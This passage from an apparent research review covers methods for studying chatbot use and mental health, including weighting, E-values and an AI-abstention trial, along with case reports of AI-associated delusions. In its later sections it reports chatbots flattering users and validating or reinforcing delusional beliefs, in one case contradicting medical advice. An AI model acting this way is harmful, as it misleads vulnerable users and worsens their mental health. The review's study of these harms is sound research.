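People also misremember how much they use an app. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' estimates with their logs. About 60% of users gave a range that matched their logged time to within 25%, and almost all the others overestimated. But most of those who misjudged how *often* they used TikTok guessed too low. Asking parents isn't a good substitute, because only about half of parents in the Pew survey said their teenager used chatbots. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*,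 63.3% of the people aged 12 to 21 who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

Random errors in measuring use tend to hide harm. Suppose 15% of heavy users and 10% of light users become depressed, the groups are equally large, and researchers misclassify a fifth of each group. They will see rates of 14% and 11%, a difference of three percentage points instead of five. But errors related to mood can make a harmless chatbot look harmful, for example if depressed teenagers remember using it more than they did. The safest plan is to take minutes of use from logs, ask teenagers brief, frequent questions about why they use the chatbot, and collect both kinds of data before anyone becomes depressed.

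### Exposure without use

Parikh and colleagues also distinguish *personal* from *ambient* exposure, an idea they borrow from research on air pollution. Ambient pollution is the concentration in the shared air, and personal exposure is what one individual breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is direct, voluntary use. Ambient exposure comes from AI that reaches people whether or not they choose to use it, such as the algorithms that rank a news feed or help decide an insurance claim, so even a teenager who has never opened a chatbot has it.

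The study of teenagers would measure only the effects of personal exposure. If AI-ranked feeds made all teenagers slightly more depressed, depression rates would rise among both heavy and light users, and the difference between them might not change. To detect an ambient effect, researchers have to compare places or periods, for example countries with different rules for AI. Parikh and colleagues concede that the two kinds of exposure can't always be separated, since someone who chooses to scroll through a feed gets both.

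### Loneliness at month six

The hardest problem is that chatbot use and loneliness can keep affecting each other during the year. Suppose researchers record use from January to June, loneliness at the end of June, use from July to December, and depression at the end of the year.

Loneliness in June confounds the effect of later use on depression, but if heavy use in the spring made some teenagers lonely, it also mediates the effect of that earlier use. Comparing teenagers who were equally lonely in June removes the part of the earlier effect that ran through loneliness, while ignoring loneliness leaves the later effect confounded, so neither analysis gives the right answer for the year as a whole.

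Inverse probability weighting can address this problem. Researchers estimate how likely each teenager was to use chatbots as much as they did, given their circumstances, and weight the teenager by one divided by that probability. Teenagers whose use was unusual for their circumstances therefore get more weight than those whose use was typical, which makes up for the shortage of similar teenagers with the same pattern of use.

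The 2,000 invented teenagers from the opening section show how the weighting works. In the version where the chatbot was harmless, 70% of the lonely teenagers and 30% of the others were heavy users. Each lonely heavy user therefore gets a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and each heavy user who wasn't lonely gets 1/0.3, or 3.33. The 700 lonely heavy users now count as 1,000, and their 140 cases of depression as 200. The 300 other heavy users also count as 1,000, and their 15 cases as 50. That makes 250 cases in 2,000, or 12.5%. The same calculation gives 12.5% for light users too. Before weighting, the rates were 15.5% for heavy users and 9.5% for light users.

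In the weighted data, loneliness is equally common among heavy and light users, as it would be on average if a coin toss had decided their use. With only one period, comparing heavy and light users who were equally lonely would have worked just as well.

### Adding a second half-year

Weighting has an advantage when there are two periods. In the other story about these teenagers, nobody was lonely at the start, and then heavy use made 700 out of 1,000 lonely, while light use made 300 out of 1,000 lonely. Suppose this happened between January and June. From July, 80% of the lonely teenagers and 20% of the others are heavy users, regardless of their earlier use. As in the original example, 20% of the lonely teenagers and 5% of the others become depressed. Use after June has no effect on depression.

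If all the teenagers had used the chatbot heavily all year, 15.5% would have become depressed, compared with 9.5% if all had used it lightly, so the true effect is 6 percentage points. The table shows the 1,240 teenagers who kept to one pattern of use all year and leaves out the 760 who switched.

| Use all year | Lonely in June | People | Depressed | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted depressed |
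|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 560 | 112 | 1.25 | 700 | 140 |
| Heavy | No | 60 | 3 | 5 | 300 | 15 |
| Light | Yes | 60 | 12 | 5 | 300 | 60 |
| Light | No | 560 | 28 | 1.25 | 700 | 35 |

Without any adjustment, 115 of 620 heavy users (18.5%) and 40 of 620 light users (6.5%) become depressed, a difference of 12 points, which is twice the true effect. Comparing teenagers who were equally lonely in June makes the effect disappear, because heavy and light users then have the same rate of depression (20% among lonely teenagers and 5% among the rest). Weighting gives 15.5% for heavy users and 9.5% for light users, and the difference of 6 points is the true effect. Weighting removes the link between loneliness in June and later use, but keeps the effect of earlier use on loneliness.

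When earlier circumstances also influence use in the first half of the year, the two probabilities multiply:

weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂),

where p₁ is the probability of the person's actual use up to June, given their circumstances in January, and p₂ is the probability of their actual use after June, given everything the researchers had recorded by then. In the table, p₁ is the same for everyone, so it makes no difference to the comparison.

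A real study could have twelve monthly periods and estimate each probability from many confounders at once. To study minutes of use instead of two categories, researchers can use the weighted data to fit a curve relating total use to the risk of depression. This is a marginal structural model, which Parikh and colleagues also recommend. To account for dropout, researchers can give extra weight to remaining participants who resemble those who left.

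Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few people get large weights. The 620 year-round heavy users in the table provide about as much information as 421 people with equal weights.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

Weighting corrects only for confounders that researchers measure, and teenagers' reasons for turning to chatbots are often private. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, people who had recently spoken with a doctor about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot. Symptoms that fall short of depression could therefore lead to both chatbot use and later depression, so researchers should include each month's PHQ-A score among the confounders.

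Some evidence supports this order of events. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) followed Chinese adolescents. According to Nagata and colleagues' summary of the results, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study is weak evidence about the chatbots teenagers use now, because it was not limited to generative AI and the journal received the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

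Weighting also requires that every kind of teenager in the study has some chance of following each pattern. If strict parents block all chatbots, their children have no counterparts among heavy users, and weighting can't fix that. Groups that nearly always or nearly never use chatbots also cause problems. If only 1% of some group are heavy users, each of them will count as 100 people, and a single case of depression could shift the result noticeably. Researchers can exclude such groups or estimate the effect of a smaller change, such as everybody using chatbots a fifth less, but they would then be answering a narrower question.

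Another assumption is that "30 minutes a day" means roughly the same thing for everyone. Parikh and colleagues point out that a chatbot adapts to each user, so people who spend the same amount of time with it receive different treatments. A lonely teenager may spend the half hour being comforted, and another may spend it joking. The study would estimate the average effect of the conversations its participants had, which might not apply to a group that talks to chatbots differently. Updates also change the treatment over time. Researchers can record the model version and compare people within the same month, but the product will probably have changed again by the time they publish.

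Finally, the usual analysis assumes that one person's use doesn't affect others. That is doubtful among teenagers, since someone who spends every evening with a chatbot has less time for friends. Suppose heavy use raises the user's risk of depression from 10% to 14%, and the risk of a friend who hardly uses chatbots from 10% to 11%. Comparing the two gives a difference of three percentage points instead of four and misses the harm to the friend. Researchers could compare whole schools with heavier and lighter use, but they would need many schools, and schools differ in other ways.

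### Checking for hidden confounding

Researchers can't prove from data that they have measured every confounder, but some checks can reveal that they have missed one. One check is to repeat the analysis with a *negative control*, here an outcome that chatbots can't affect but that shares a suspected confounder with depression. For example, trouble at home could lead a teenager to use a chatbot heavily and also cause depression, and it might be more common in families where a parent loses their job. If the parents of heavy users still lose their jobs more often after weighting, the weights probably haven't fully adjusted for trouble at home. Appendicitis would be a poor control because it has little to do with trouble at home. Even a well-chosen control can reassure researchers only about the confounders it shares with depression.

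Researchers can also look for natural experiments, in which use changes for reasons unrelated to the users' moods. Parikh and colleagues suggest changes to a platform's safety filters or to the law. Suppose a company makes its chatbot much less affectionate overnight. Over the next six months, the share of its teenage users with high depression scores falls from 6% to 5%, while the share among users of a rival product rises from 5% to 5.5%. The estimated effect of the change is

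(5 − 6) − (5.5 − 5) = −1.5 percentage points.

This calculation removes lasting differences between the two groups and anything that affects both equally, such as exams. It assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The result would also be misleading if unhappy users moved to the rival because they missed the affection. The change also has to last. The flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 was available for only a few days, which is hardly long enough to study depression.

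The *E-value* measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. It uses the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common among heavy users as among light users, and multiplies the risk of depression by *b*. The largest risk ratio it could produce by itself is

a × b / (a + b − 1).

Setting *a* and *b* equal and solving for them gives

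E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 1.3, the E-value is 1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3), or 1.92. A confounder could explain the whole result if it were 1.92 times as common among heavy users and multiplied the risk of depression by 1.92, but not if both figures were lower.

An E-value of 1.92 isn't very reassuring here, because a confounder strongly linked to either heavy use or depression can produce the same result with a weaker link to the other. If early symptoms multiplied the risk of depression by four, they would only need to be 1.44 times as common among heavy users to produce a risk ratio of 1.3. The figures on people who had spoken with a doctor suggest such an imbalance is realistic.

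Readers also need to know whether a study reports an odds ratio or a risk ratio, because the E-value formula uses risk ratios. Perlis and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.29 for daily AI use and depression, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.20. The E-value is therefore 1.69, not the 1.90 that comes from putting 1.29 into the formula. An E-value addresses only confounding, so it can't rule out reverse causation.

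### Cohorts that could answer the question

Parikh and colleagues write that researchers have yet to establish cohorts that link AI use to health over time. The studies by Huang and colleagues and by Folk and Dunn make that claim slightly too strong, but neither comes close to the design described here.

Born in Bradford: Age of Wonder, an English study that follows secondary school pupils over several years, may be the most promising youth cohort. The survey by Yap and colleagues piloted its new questionnaire in 2024/25. The questionnaire has separate questions about using AI socially, for advice and for schoolwork, a distinction that could improve most surveys of AI use. The researchers plan to use the full 2025/26 data to examine links between AI use and mental health.

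The Bradford questionnaire does not measure time spent using AI, though, so five minutes a day and three hours a day both count as "daily". The pilot covered three schools where 71.6% of participants were of Pakistani heritage and 87.7% lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods. These pupils rarely appear in research on AI, which makes the data valuable, but the rates of use may not apply elsewhere. Yearly surveys would also not show whether loneliness or heavier use came first if both began between two surveys.

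The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed thousands of American children since they were nine or ten. It has detailed records of their mental health from before ChatGPT existed, which a new cohort could not provide. But the ABCD Study's *Novel Technologies* lists its screen-time questions up to the seventh yearly follow-up, and none are about chatbots. The study's phone logs record time spent in apps only for Android users. It stopped collecting keystrokes from iPhones in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, because participants found the special keyboard a burden. Future data releases will include app use on iPhones. However, the participants are now reaching adulthood, so a study of 13-year-olds will need a younger cohort.

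## Two weeks without AI, and what people do instead

Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with other people, but they couldn't tell from their surveys whether the chatbot was the reason. Researchers can test this by changing how much people use AI and measuring their social lives. For people who already use AI every day, the simplest change is to have them stop using it.

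Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Between May and July 2026, they studied 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day.

Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Most (84.4%) used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only 3.2% of the topics in their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether using AI for practical tasks, such as recipes, emails and spreadsheets, can affect how lonely people are.

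Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked their lists of recent ChatGPT conversations, so it could detect messages they sent from a phone. It could not detect their use of other companies' phone apps, so the researchers also asked them whether they had avoided AI.

### Less loneliness, but no better mood

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

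| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Social interactions per day | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising per day | 0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |

A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the people who abstained for two weeks would be less lonely than the average person in the other group. The abstract also reports a statistically significant increase in time spent socialising. In the daily surveys, the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the growth in the gap from day to day was.

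Going without AI for two weeks had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general well-being. Kirk and colleagues also found no clear change in emotional health in a month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots, so a few weeks may be too short for a change to appear.

Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The 95% confidence intervals, estimated from the p-values, run from about 0.01 to 0.19 during the break and from about 0.03 to 0.30 afterwards. They overlap too much to show that the effect grew.

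### Taking AI away and introducing it

Most earlier experiments asked people to start using a chatbot or increase their use of one. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao says the team wanted to study sustained use because AI assistants were already common. Someone who tries a chatbot for an experiment has no habits built around it and may never have wanted one, while an established user may already have stopped asking colleagues for help. Experiments with new users will also become harder to run as more people start using AI.

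People who stop using AI don't necessarily return to their earlier habits, though. An office worker might have asked colleagues five questions a day before ChatGPT and now ask two. During a two-week break, the worker might ask only three, because the colleagues have moved or have got used to not being asked. The experiment would then show only a third of the contact that AI had displaced. Or the worker might ask seven, having forgotten how to look things up alone, and the experiment would exaggerate the displacement.

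The experiment measures the effect of a break on current users, which may differ from the effect of never having started. Participants also stopped using AI while their friends and colleagues kept using it. If a whole office gave up ChatGPT, coworkers would have more questions to ask one another, and the effect could be larger.

The results may not extend to the people who depend on AI most. Everyone in the experiment was willing to give it up for $40 a week, and people who feel distressed without a chatbot would probably have refused.

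### Years of use and minutes a day

Abstaining reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the effect did not vary with daily minutes of AI use. The interaction coefficient, which measures how the effect changes as a characteristic increases, was −0.109 for account age (p = 0.021) and 0.002 for daily minutes (p = 0.965).

The first figure probably refers to one standard deviation of account age. If so, people whose accounts were that much older than average became about 0.21 standard deviations less lonely, while those whose accounts were that much newer than average got no benefit.

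A person's dose of AI depends on how long they have been using it as well as how much they use it each day. Someone who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day over three years spends about 274 hours with it, while someone who uses it for an hour a day over six months spends about 183. Ranking them by daily minutes would wrongly put the second person first. Epidemiologists know this problem from tobacco, where the number of years a person has smoked affects their risk of lung cancer more than the number of cigarettes they smoke a day.

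Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up has a larger effect. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign when people opened their accounts. People who signed up early may be more likely to work with computers, for example, and may have more colleagues they can ask when ChatGPT is unavailable. Random assignment to abstain makes the average effect credible, but it doesn't explain why the effect differs between people.

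The result for daily minutes is also unclear. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.09, so the data allow for an effect nearly twice as large among people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average. People estimated their own minutes, which adds noise, and the experiment excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day. The two coefficients differ by 0.11, which could be due to chance if they are roughly independent.

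If later experiments confirm the pattern, minutes spent with AI may be the wrong measure of how much human contact it displaces. Asking ChatGPT a question about a spreadsheet takes two minutes, but asking a colleague might have led to having lunch together. Researchers could instead count the requests that people now take to AI but used to take to another person.

### Dropout, money and broken rules

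By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the abstainers and 26% of the control group had dropped out. The control group's one-day break was meant partly to keep the dropout rates similar, but the abstainers received $80 if they kept to the rule, compared with $5.71 for the control group.

Unequal dropout could produce a false effect if the people who left had become less lonely than those who stayed, perhaps because they had made plans and lost interest in surveys. More of them would then be missing from the control group, making it look lonelier than it was. If dropouts differed from the others by the same amount, x, in both groups, the resulting error would be

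(0.26 − 0.14) × x = 0.12x.

To explain a difference of 0.10, x would have to be more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is hard to believe over two weeks. If only the control group's dropouts were unusual, they would need to have improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than the people who stayed, which is more plausible but still a large difference. The researchers also weighted the remaining participants to make up for those who left, and got similar estimates.

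Participants' expectations are a more serious concern. Everyone knew how long their break was, and many people believe time away from technology is good for them, so some may have reported less loneliness because they expected to feel less lonely. Mood and general well-being did not change, which counts against this explanation, since people who wanted to give a good account of their break would probably have said they felt happier too.

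The follow-up survey gives some reason to doubt participants' self-reports. People from the 14-day group reported using AI less than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups, though the records varied too much to prove the reports wrong. Nobody checked the reports of social contact against phone records or with friends.

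Of the abstainers who finished, 81% kept to the rule for the full 14 days, and 92% of the control group went without AI for their single day. The main analysis estimates an intention-to-treat effect, so rule-breaking dilutes it. If the rule-breakers gained nothing from their partial break, the effect on those who complied was about 0.10 / 0.81, or 0.12 standard deviations. The control group's day without AI may also have diluted the effect slightly.

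The researchers had planned a sample large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the difference they found. With the precision they achieved, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result would overstate it by at least three quarters. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people before relying on the figure of 0.10.

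Zhao and colleagues also changed their main analysis after registering their plan. They had intended to compare scores at the beginning and end but instead used all the surveys. They report that an analysis close to the original one gave estimates of similar size and direction. OpenAI's grant programme for mental health research helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

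### Did people ask each other for help?

People without ChatGPT may have become less lonely because they took their questions to friends, relatives and colleagues. Some participants described doing this, for example by asking family members for recipes, but only 7.7% of the abstainers' written answers mentioned it. If those people accounted for the entire average effect, they would have become about 1.3 standard deviations less lonely on average (0.10 / 0.077), which is an implausibly large change from asking other people questions.

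After two weeks without AI, 41.5% of people described an improvement in their social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described mixed or worse interactions. In 18.8% of answers, people said they had sought out more interaction, such as by staying longer in conversations. Another 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% felt more present when they talked to someone. Either many more people turned to others without mentioning it, or the break also worked in other ways. These answers came only from people who gave up AI, so they don't show how many people would have reported an improvement after two ordinary weeks.

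The researchers also estimated how much of the drop in loneliness was explained by socialising. They used social behaviour after one week to predict loneliness at the end, so the possible cause was measured before the effect. More time spent socialising accounted for 0.025 standard deviations of the drop (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.057), and greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for 0.054 (0.010 to 0.104). These estimates come from separate models and probably overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

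This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment randomized only who gave up AI, not who then went out more. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the break increased contact with other people, but weaker evidence that this contact is why loneliness fell.

### A chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

Zhao and colleagues let people decide what to do instead of using AI. Other researchers have chosen the alternative themselves, and their conclusions about chatbots depend heavily on that choice.

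The University of British Columbia experiment described earlier compared texting a fellow student with chatting to the chatbot Sam and keeping a diary. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes Sam as designed to offer consistent support based on research into relationships. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

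Sam therefore did about seven percentage points worse than a fellow student. According to UBC, the researchers caution that the experiment does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier.

The students who texted each other had an advantage besides a human partner, because they met briefly in person before they began (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). De Freitas (2026) raises the same objection in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and adds that it was unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The comparison seems fair on memory, at least, since Ruo-Ning Li, who led the experiment, told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better* that Sam could pick up a topic from several days before.

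Sam failed even though it scored higher for empathy than the human partners when the researchers had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people. When the chat rooms stayed open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students with Sam, and about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details.

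De Freitas cites experiments with more favourable results, in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Timing probably explains much of the disagreement, because those experiments measured loneliness around the time of a conversation. De Freitas notes that the relief did not accumulate over a week of daily use. The UBC students also reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, but they were no less lonely at the end of the two weeks.

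Comparing a chatbot with nothing at all favors the chatbot even more. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion became less lonely than students without the app. Some of that benefit could come from the attention, the daily routine or the expectation of feeling better, which the other group lacked. Giving the comparison group a diary or another daily task helps to rule these out.

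### A companion chatbot or word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, which would not be expected to reduce loneliness. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The researchers analysed the 155 people who completed the study, who did their task on more than six days a week on average.

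At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. With about 78 people in each group, comparing final scores alone gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. It would usually have missed an effect of 0.10, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict.

Even a much larger version of this study could miss displacement. Both groups spent the same ten minutes a day on something they did alone. If losing that time for other activities made people lonelier, it would do so in both groups, and comparing them would not show the effect. Word games are a good comparison for testing whether talking to a chatbot does harm that other time alone on a phone does not.

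The groups did differ in one result, their desire for company and support. After one and two weeks, it was stronger among the chatbot users, who averaged about 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 among the people with word games. The difference was gone by the third week. It is hard to say whether the stronger desire was good or bad, because agreeing that "I want or need company right now" could mean that someone is keen to see friends or feels neglected.

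Replika was not especially habit-forming in this group. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of those from the word-game group said they had kept playing. But the researchers had assigned the Replika users to the app, and they had not gone looking for a companion themselves.

People who saw Replika as more human also said it had done more good for their relationships. Their scores for social health showed no such pattern, so users' opinions of how a chatbot has affected their social lives may be unreliable.

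### Flattery and the effort of being understood

A chatbot might also make human contact less appealing without taking any time away from it. In their experiments on sycophantic AI, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral version of the same chatbot, both running on GPT-4o.

In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one version and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. People who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

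These are predictions after a single conversation. The researchers did not observe whether anyone avoided the friend, or whether talking to the friend took more effort. The evidence about repeated use comes from their three-week trial, in which the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction with real-world social contact.

How understood people felt by the AI may partly explain the fall in satisfaction. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. It narrowed mainly because people felt more understood by the AI, as they did not feel significantly less understood by their friends. The researchers think that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their statistical model attributes about 41% of the fall in satisfaction to the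 narrower gap, but the gap itself was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused that share of the fall.

The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, which shows only that flattery did not reduce social time beyond any effect of using a chatbot. People in both groups had up to 12 conversations with an AI, so comparing the groups can't show whether those conversations replaced ones with friends. The trial also included people with no chatbot, but they completed only the first and last surveys, and the main results compare the chatbots with one another.

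### Three kinds of loss

These experiments examine different ways AI could leave someone worse off. In *direct harm*, the conversation itself is bad for the user, as when flattery makes them like their friends less. In a *lost opportunity*, the conversation does no damage but takes the place of something better. In the *replacement of human help*, AI answers questions that people would otherwise have asked each other, so they lose contact they weren't deliberately seeking. The last two are both forms of displacement.

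| Comparison group | What it can reveal | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different version of the chatbot | Direct harm from one feature | Ibrahim and colleagues | Less satisfaction with social contact, no change in social time |
| A solitary task of the same length | Direct harm from talking to a chatbot | Guingrich and Graziano | No significant difference in loneliness |
| A person to talk to | Lost opportunity | Li, Folk and colleagues | Loneliness fell by about 9% with a person and 2% with a chatbot |
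| Similar users who give up AI | Replacement of human help, mixed with all other effects | Zhao and colleagues | More contact in person, slightly less loneliness |

How much people lose by using a chatbot depends on what they would have done instead. Universities don't usually give lonely students a texting partner, so the UBC experiment shows how much better the alternative could be, not how much a typical user loses. Suppose one in five chatbot conversations replaces a conversation with another student, and the rest replace something as ineffective as the diary. The average user would then miss out on a reduction in loneliness of about 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 percentage points. If chatbots replaced only television and scrolling, the loss might be zero.

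People in an abstention experiment fill the time in their own way, so the researcher doesn't have to guess this proportion. But the experiment can't separate the causes of a change. Loneliness might fall during a break because people ask colleagues for help, because they look at their phones less, or because the chatbot had been doing something harmful.

Testing whether a particular feature is harmful requires comparing versions of the chatbot with and without it. A university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme that pairs up students should compare those two. Someone deciding whether to take a break from ChatGPT needs results from an experiment in which people stop using it.

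A larger trial could compare four groups of regular users. One group would keep its AI assistants. The other three would give them up, with one getting nothing in return, one getting a solitary task to fill the time, and one getting a person to ask questions. If loneliness fell only in the group with a person to ask, the likely reason would be that AI use had been replacing help from other people. If it fell just as much with the solitary task, something about using the AI would be a better explanation. The trial would need about 6,300 people, ten times as many as Zhao and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups from final scores alone.

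## Reports of delusions and other rare, severe harms

The trials described so far can detect small average changes in loneliness, but they are much too small to detect a harm that affects one user in ten thousand. The best-known rare harm is "AI psychosis", the popular name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Most reported patients have delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence, but not the hallucinations or disordered thought that psychosis can also involve. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

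### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose that none of the 2,028 people in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots had developed delusions. If the true risk over the month was p, the chance of seeing no cases was (1 − p)^2028. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so a higher risk would very probably have produced at least one case. In general, if researchers see no cases among n people, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

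3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rate of 3/2,028 would affect about 1.5 million of a billion users. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, researchers would need to study 300,000 participants and find no cases among them.

The rule applies only to people who are like the participants and use a chatbot as they did. To protect participants, trials often exclude people with a history of psychosis and withdraw anyone who becomes unwell, which also removes the people most at risk. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes on weekdays, while some of the people in the reports below talked to one for most of their waking hours.

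Roughly 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so one would expect about 0.04 new cases in a four-week trial of 2,028 people. Even if chatbots doubled the risk, researchers would need about a dozen such trials to expect one case.

### Patients with several possible causes

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, as *The Parallel Consultation* recounts. Doctors have since described individual patients. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), Østergaard reports on a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then for advice on personal matters. Over eight weeks, he became manic and convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect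 Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But first episodes of mania also occur in young adults who have never used a chatbot, and mania itself can make someone write all night.

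Other reports contain clearer rival explanations for the psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that a chatbot could help her reach her dead sibling. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), she had a 36-hour sleep deficit and had started taking stimulants again before she fell ill, and either can bring on psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for a first psychotic episode when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) attributes the patient's illness to drugs, although the chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

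### 185 reports to a support group

The largest collection of such accounts so far comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that invites people to report harm from chatbots through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses received between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers removed empty, duplicate and very brief responses, which left 95 reports from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. The head of the support group is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London coded the reports independently.

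Two clinicians read each report and recorded whether each feature, such as a delusion or a hospital admission, was present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third settled disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The clinicians agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports, with a moderate kappa of 0.52. They agreed about harm to others in 93.5%, but kappa was only 0.27. Very few reports mention harm to others, so two clinicians would agree about 91% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.35 for whether the user had developed a new mental illness, which matters most for the question of cause.

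In the final coding, 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%) included delusions. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and in 50 of the 102 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all the reports, 39 people had been hospitalized and 31 had lost a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. The two kinds of report differed considerably.

| Feature | Users' own reports (95) | Other people's reports (90) |
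|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| New mental illness suspected | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (form did not ask) |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that people with delusions often don't recognise them, and that relatives may report the more severe cases. The form's wording probably matters too, because it included a direct question to relatives about whether the person had isolated themselves.

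Among users who reported for themselves, more than half had an earlier diagnosis of mental illness, though only 8.4% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The paper also gives a figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness among all 185 people, but this doesn't mean the rest had been healthy, because the form for relatives didn't ask about it.

These percentages don't measure the risk to users, because the researchers know how many reports they received but not how many people used chatbots without harm or were harmed and never reported it. The percentages also don't show which harms are most common among harmed users. For example, if someone with delusions were ten times as likely to be the subject of a report as someone with another harm, delusions could account for 55% of reports but affect only 11% of harmed users.

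Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, found a very different mix of harms in posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Their category for mental-health harms and harmful outputs accounted for 4.7% of the classified posts, compared with 14.9% for addiction, dependency and the loss of relationships. People in an addiction forum are likely to write about addiction, just as people who contact a group known for helping with AI delusions are more likely to have experienced them.

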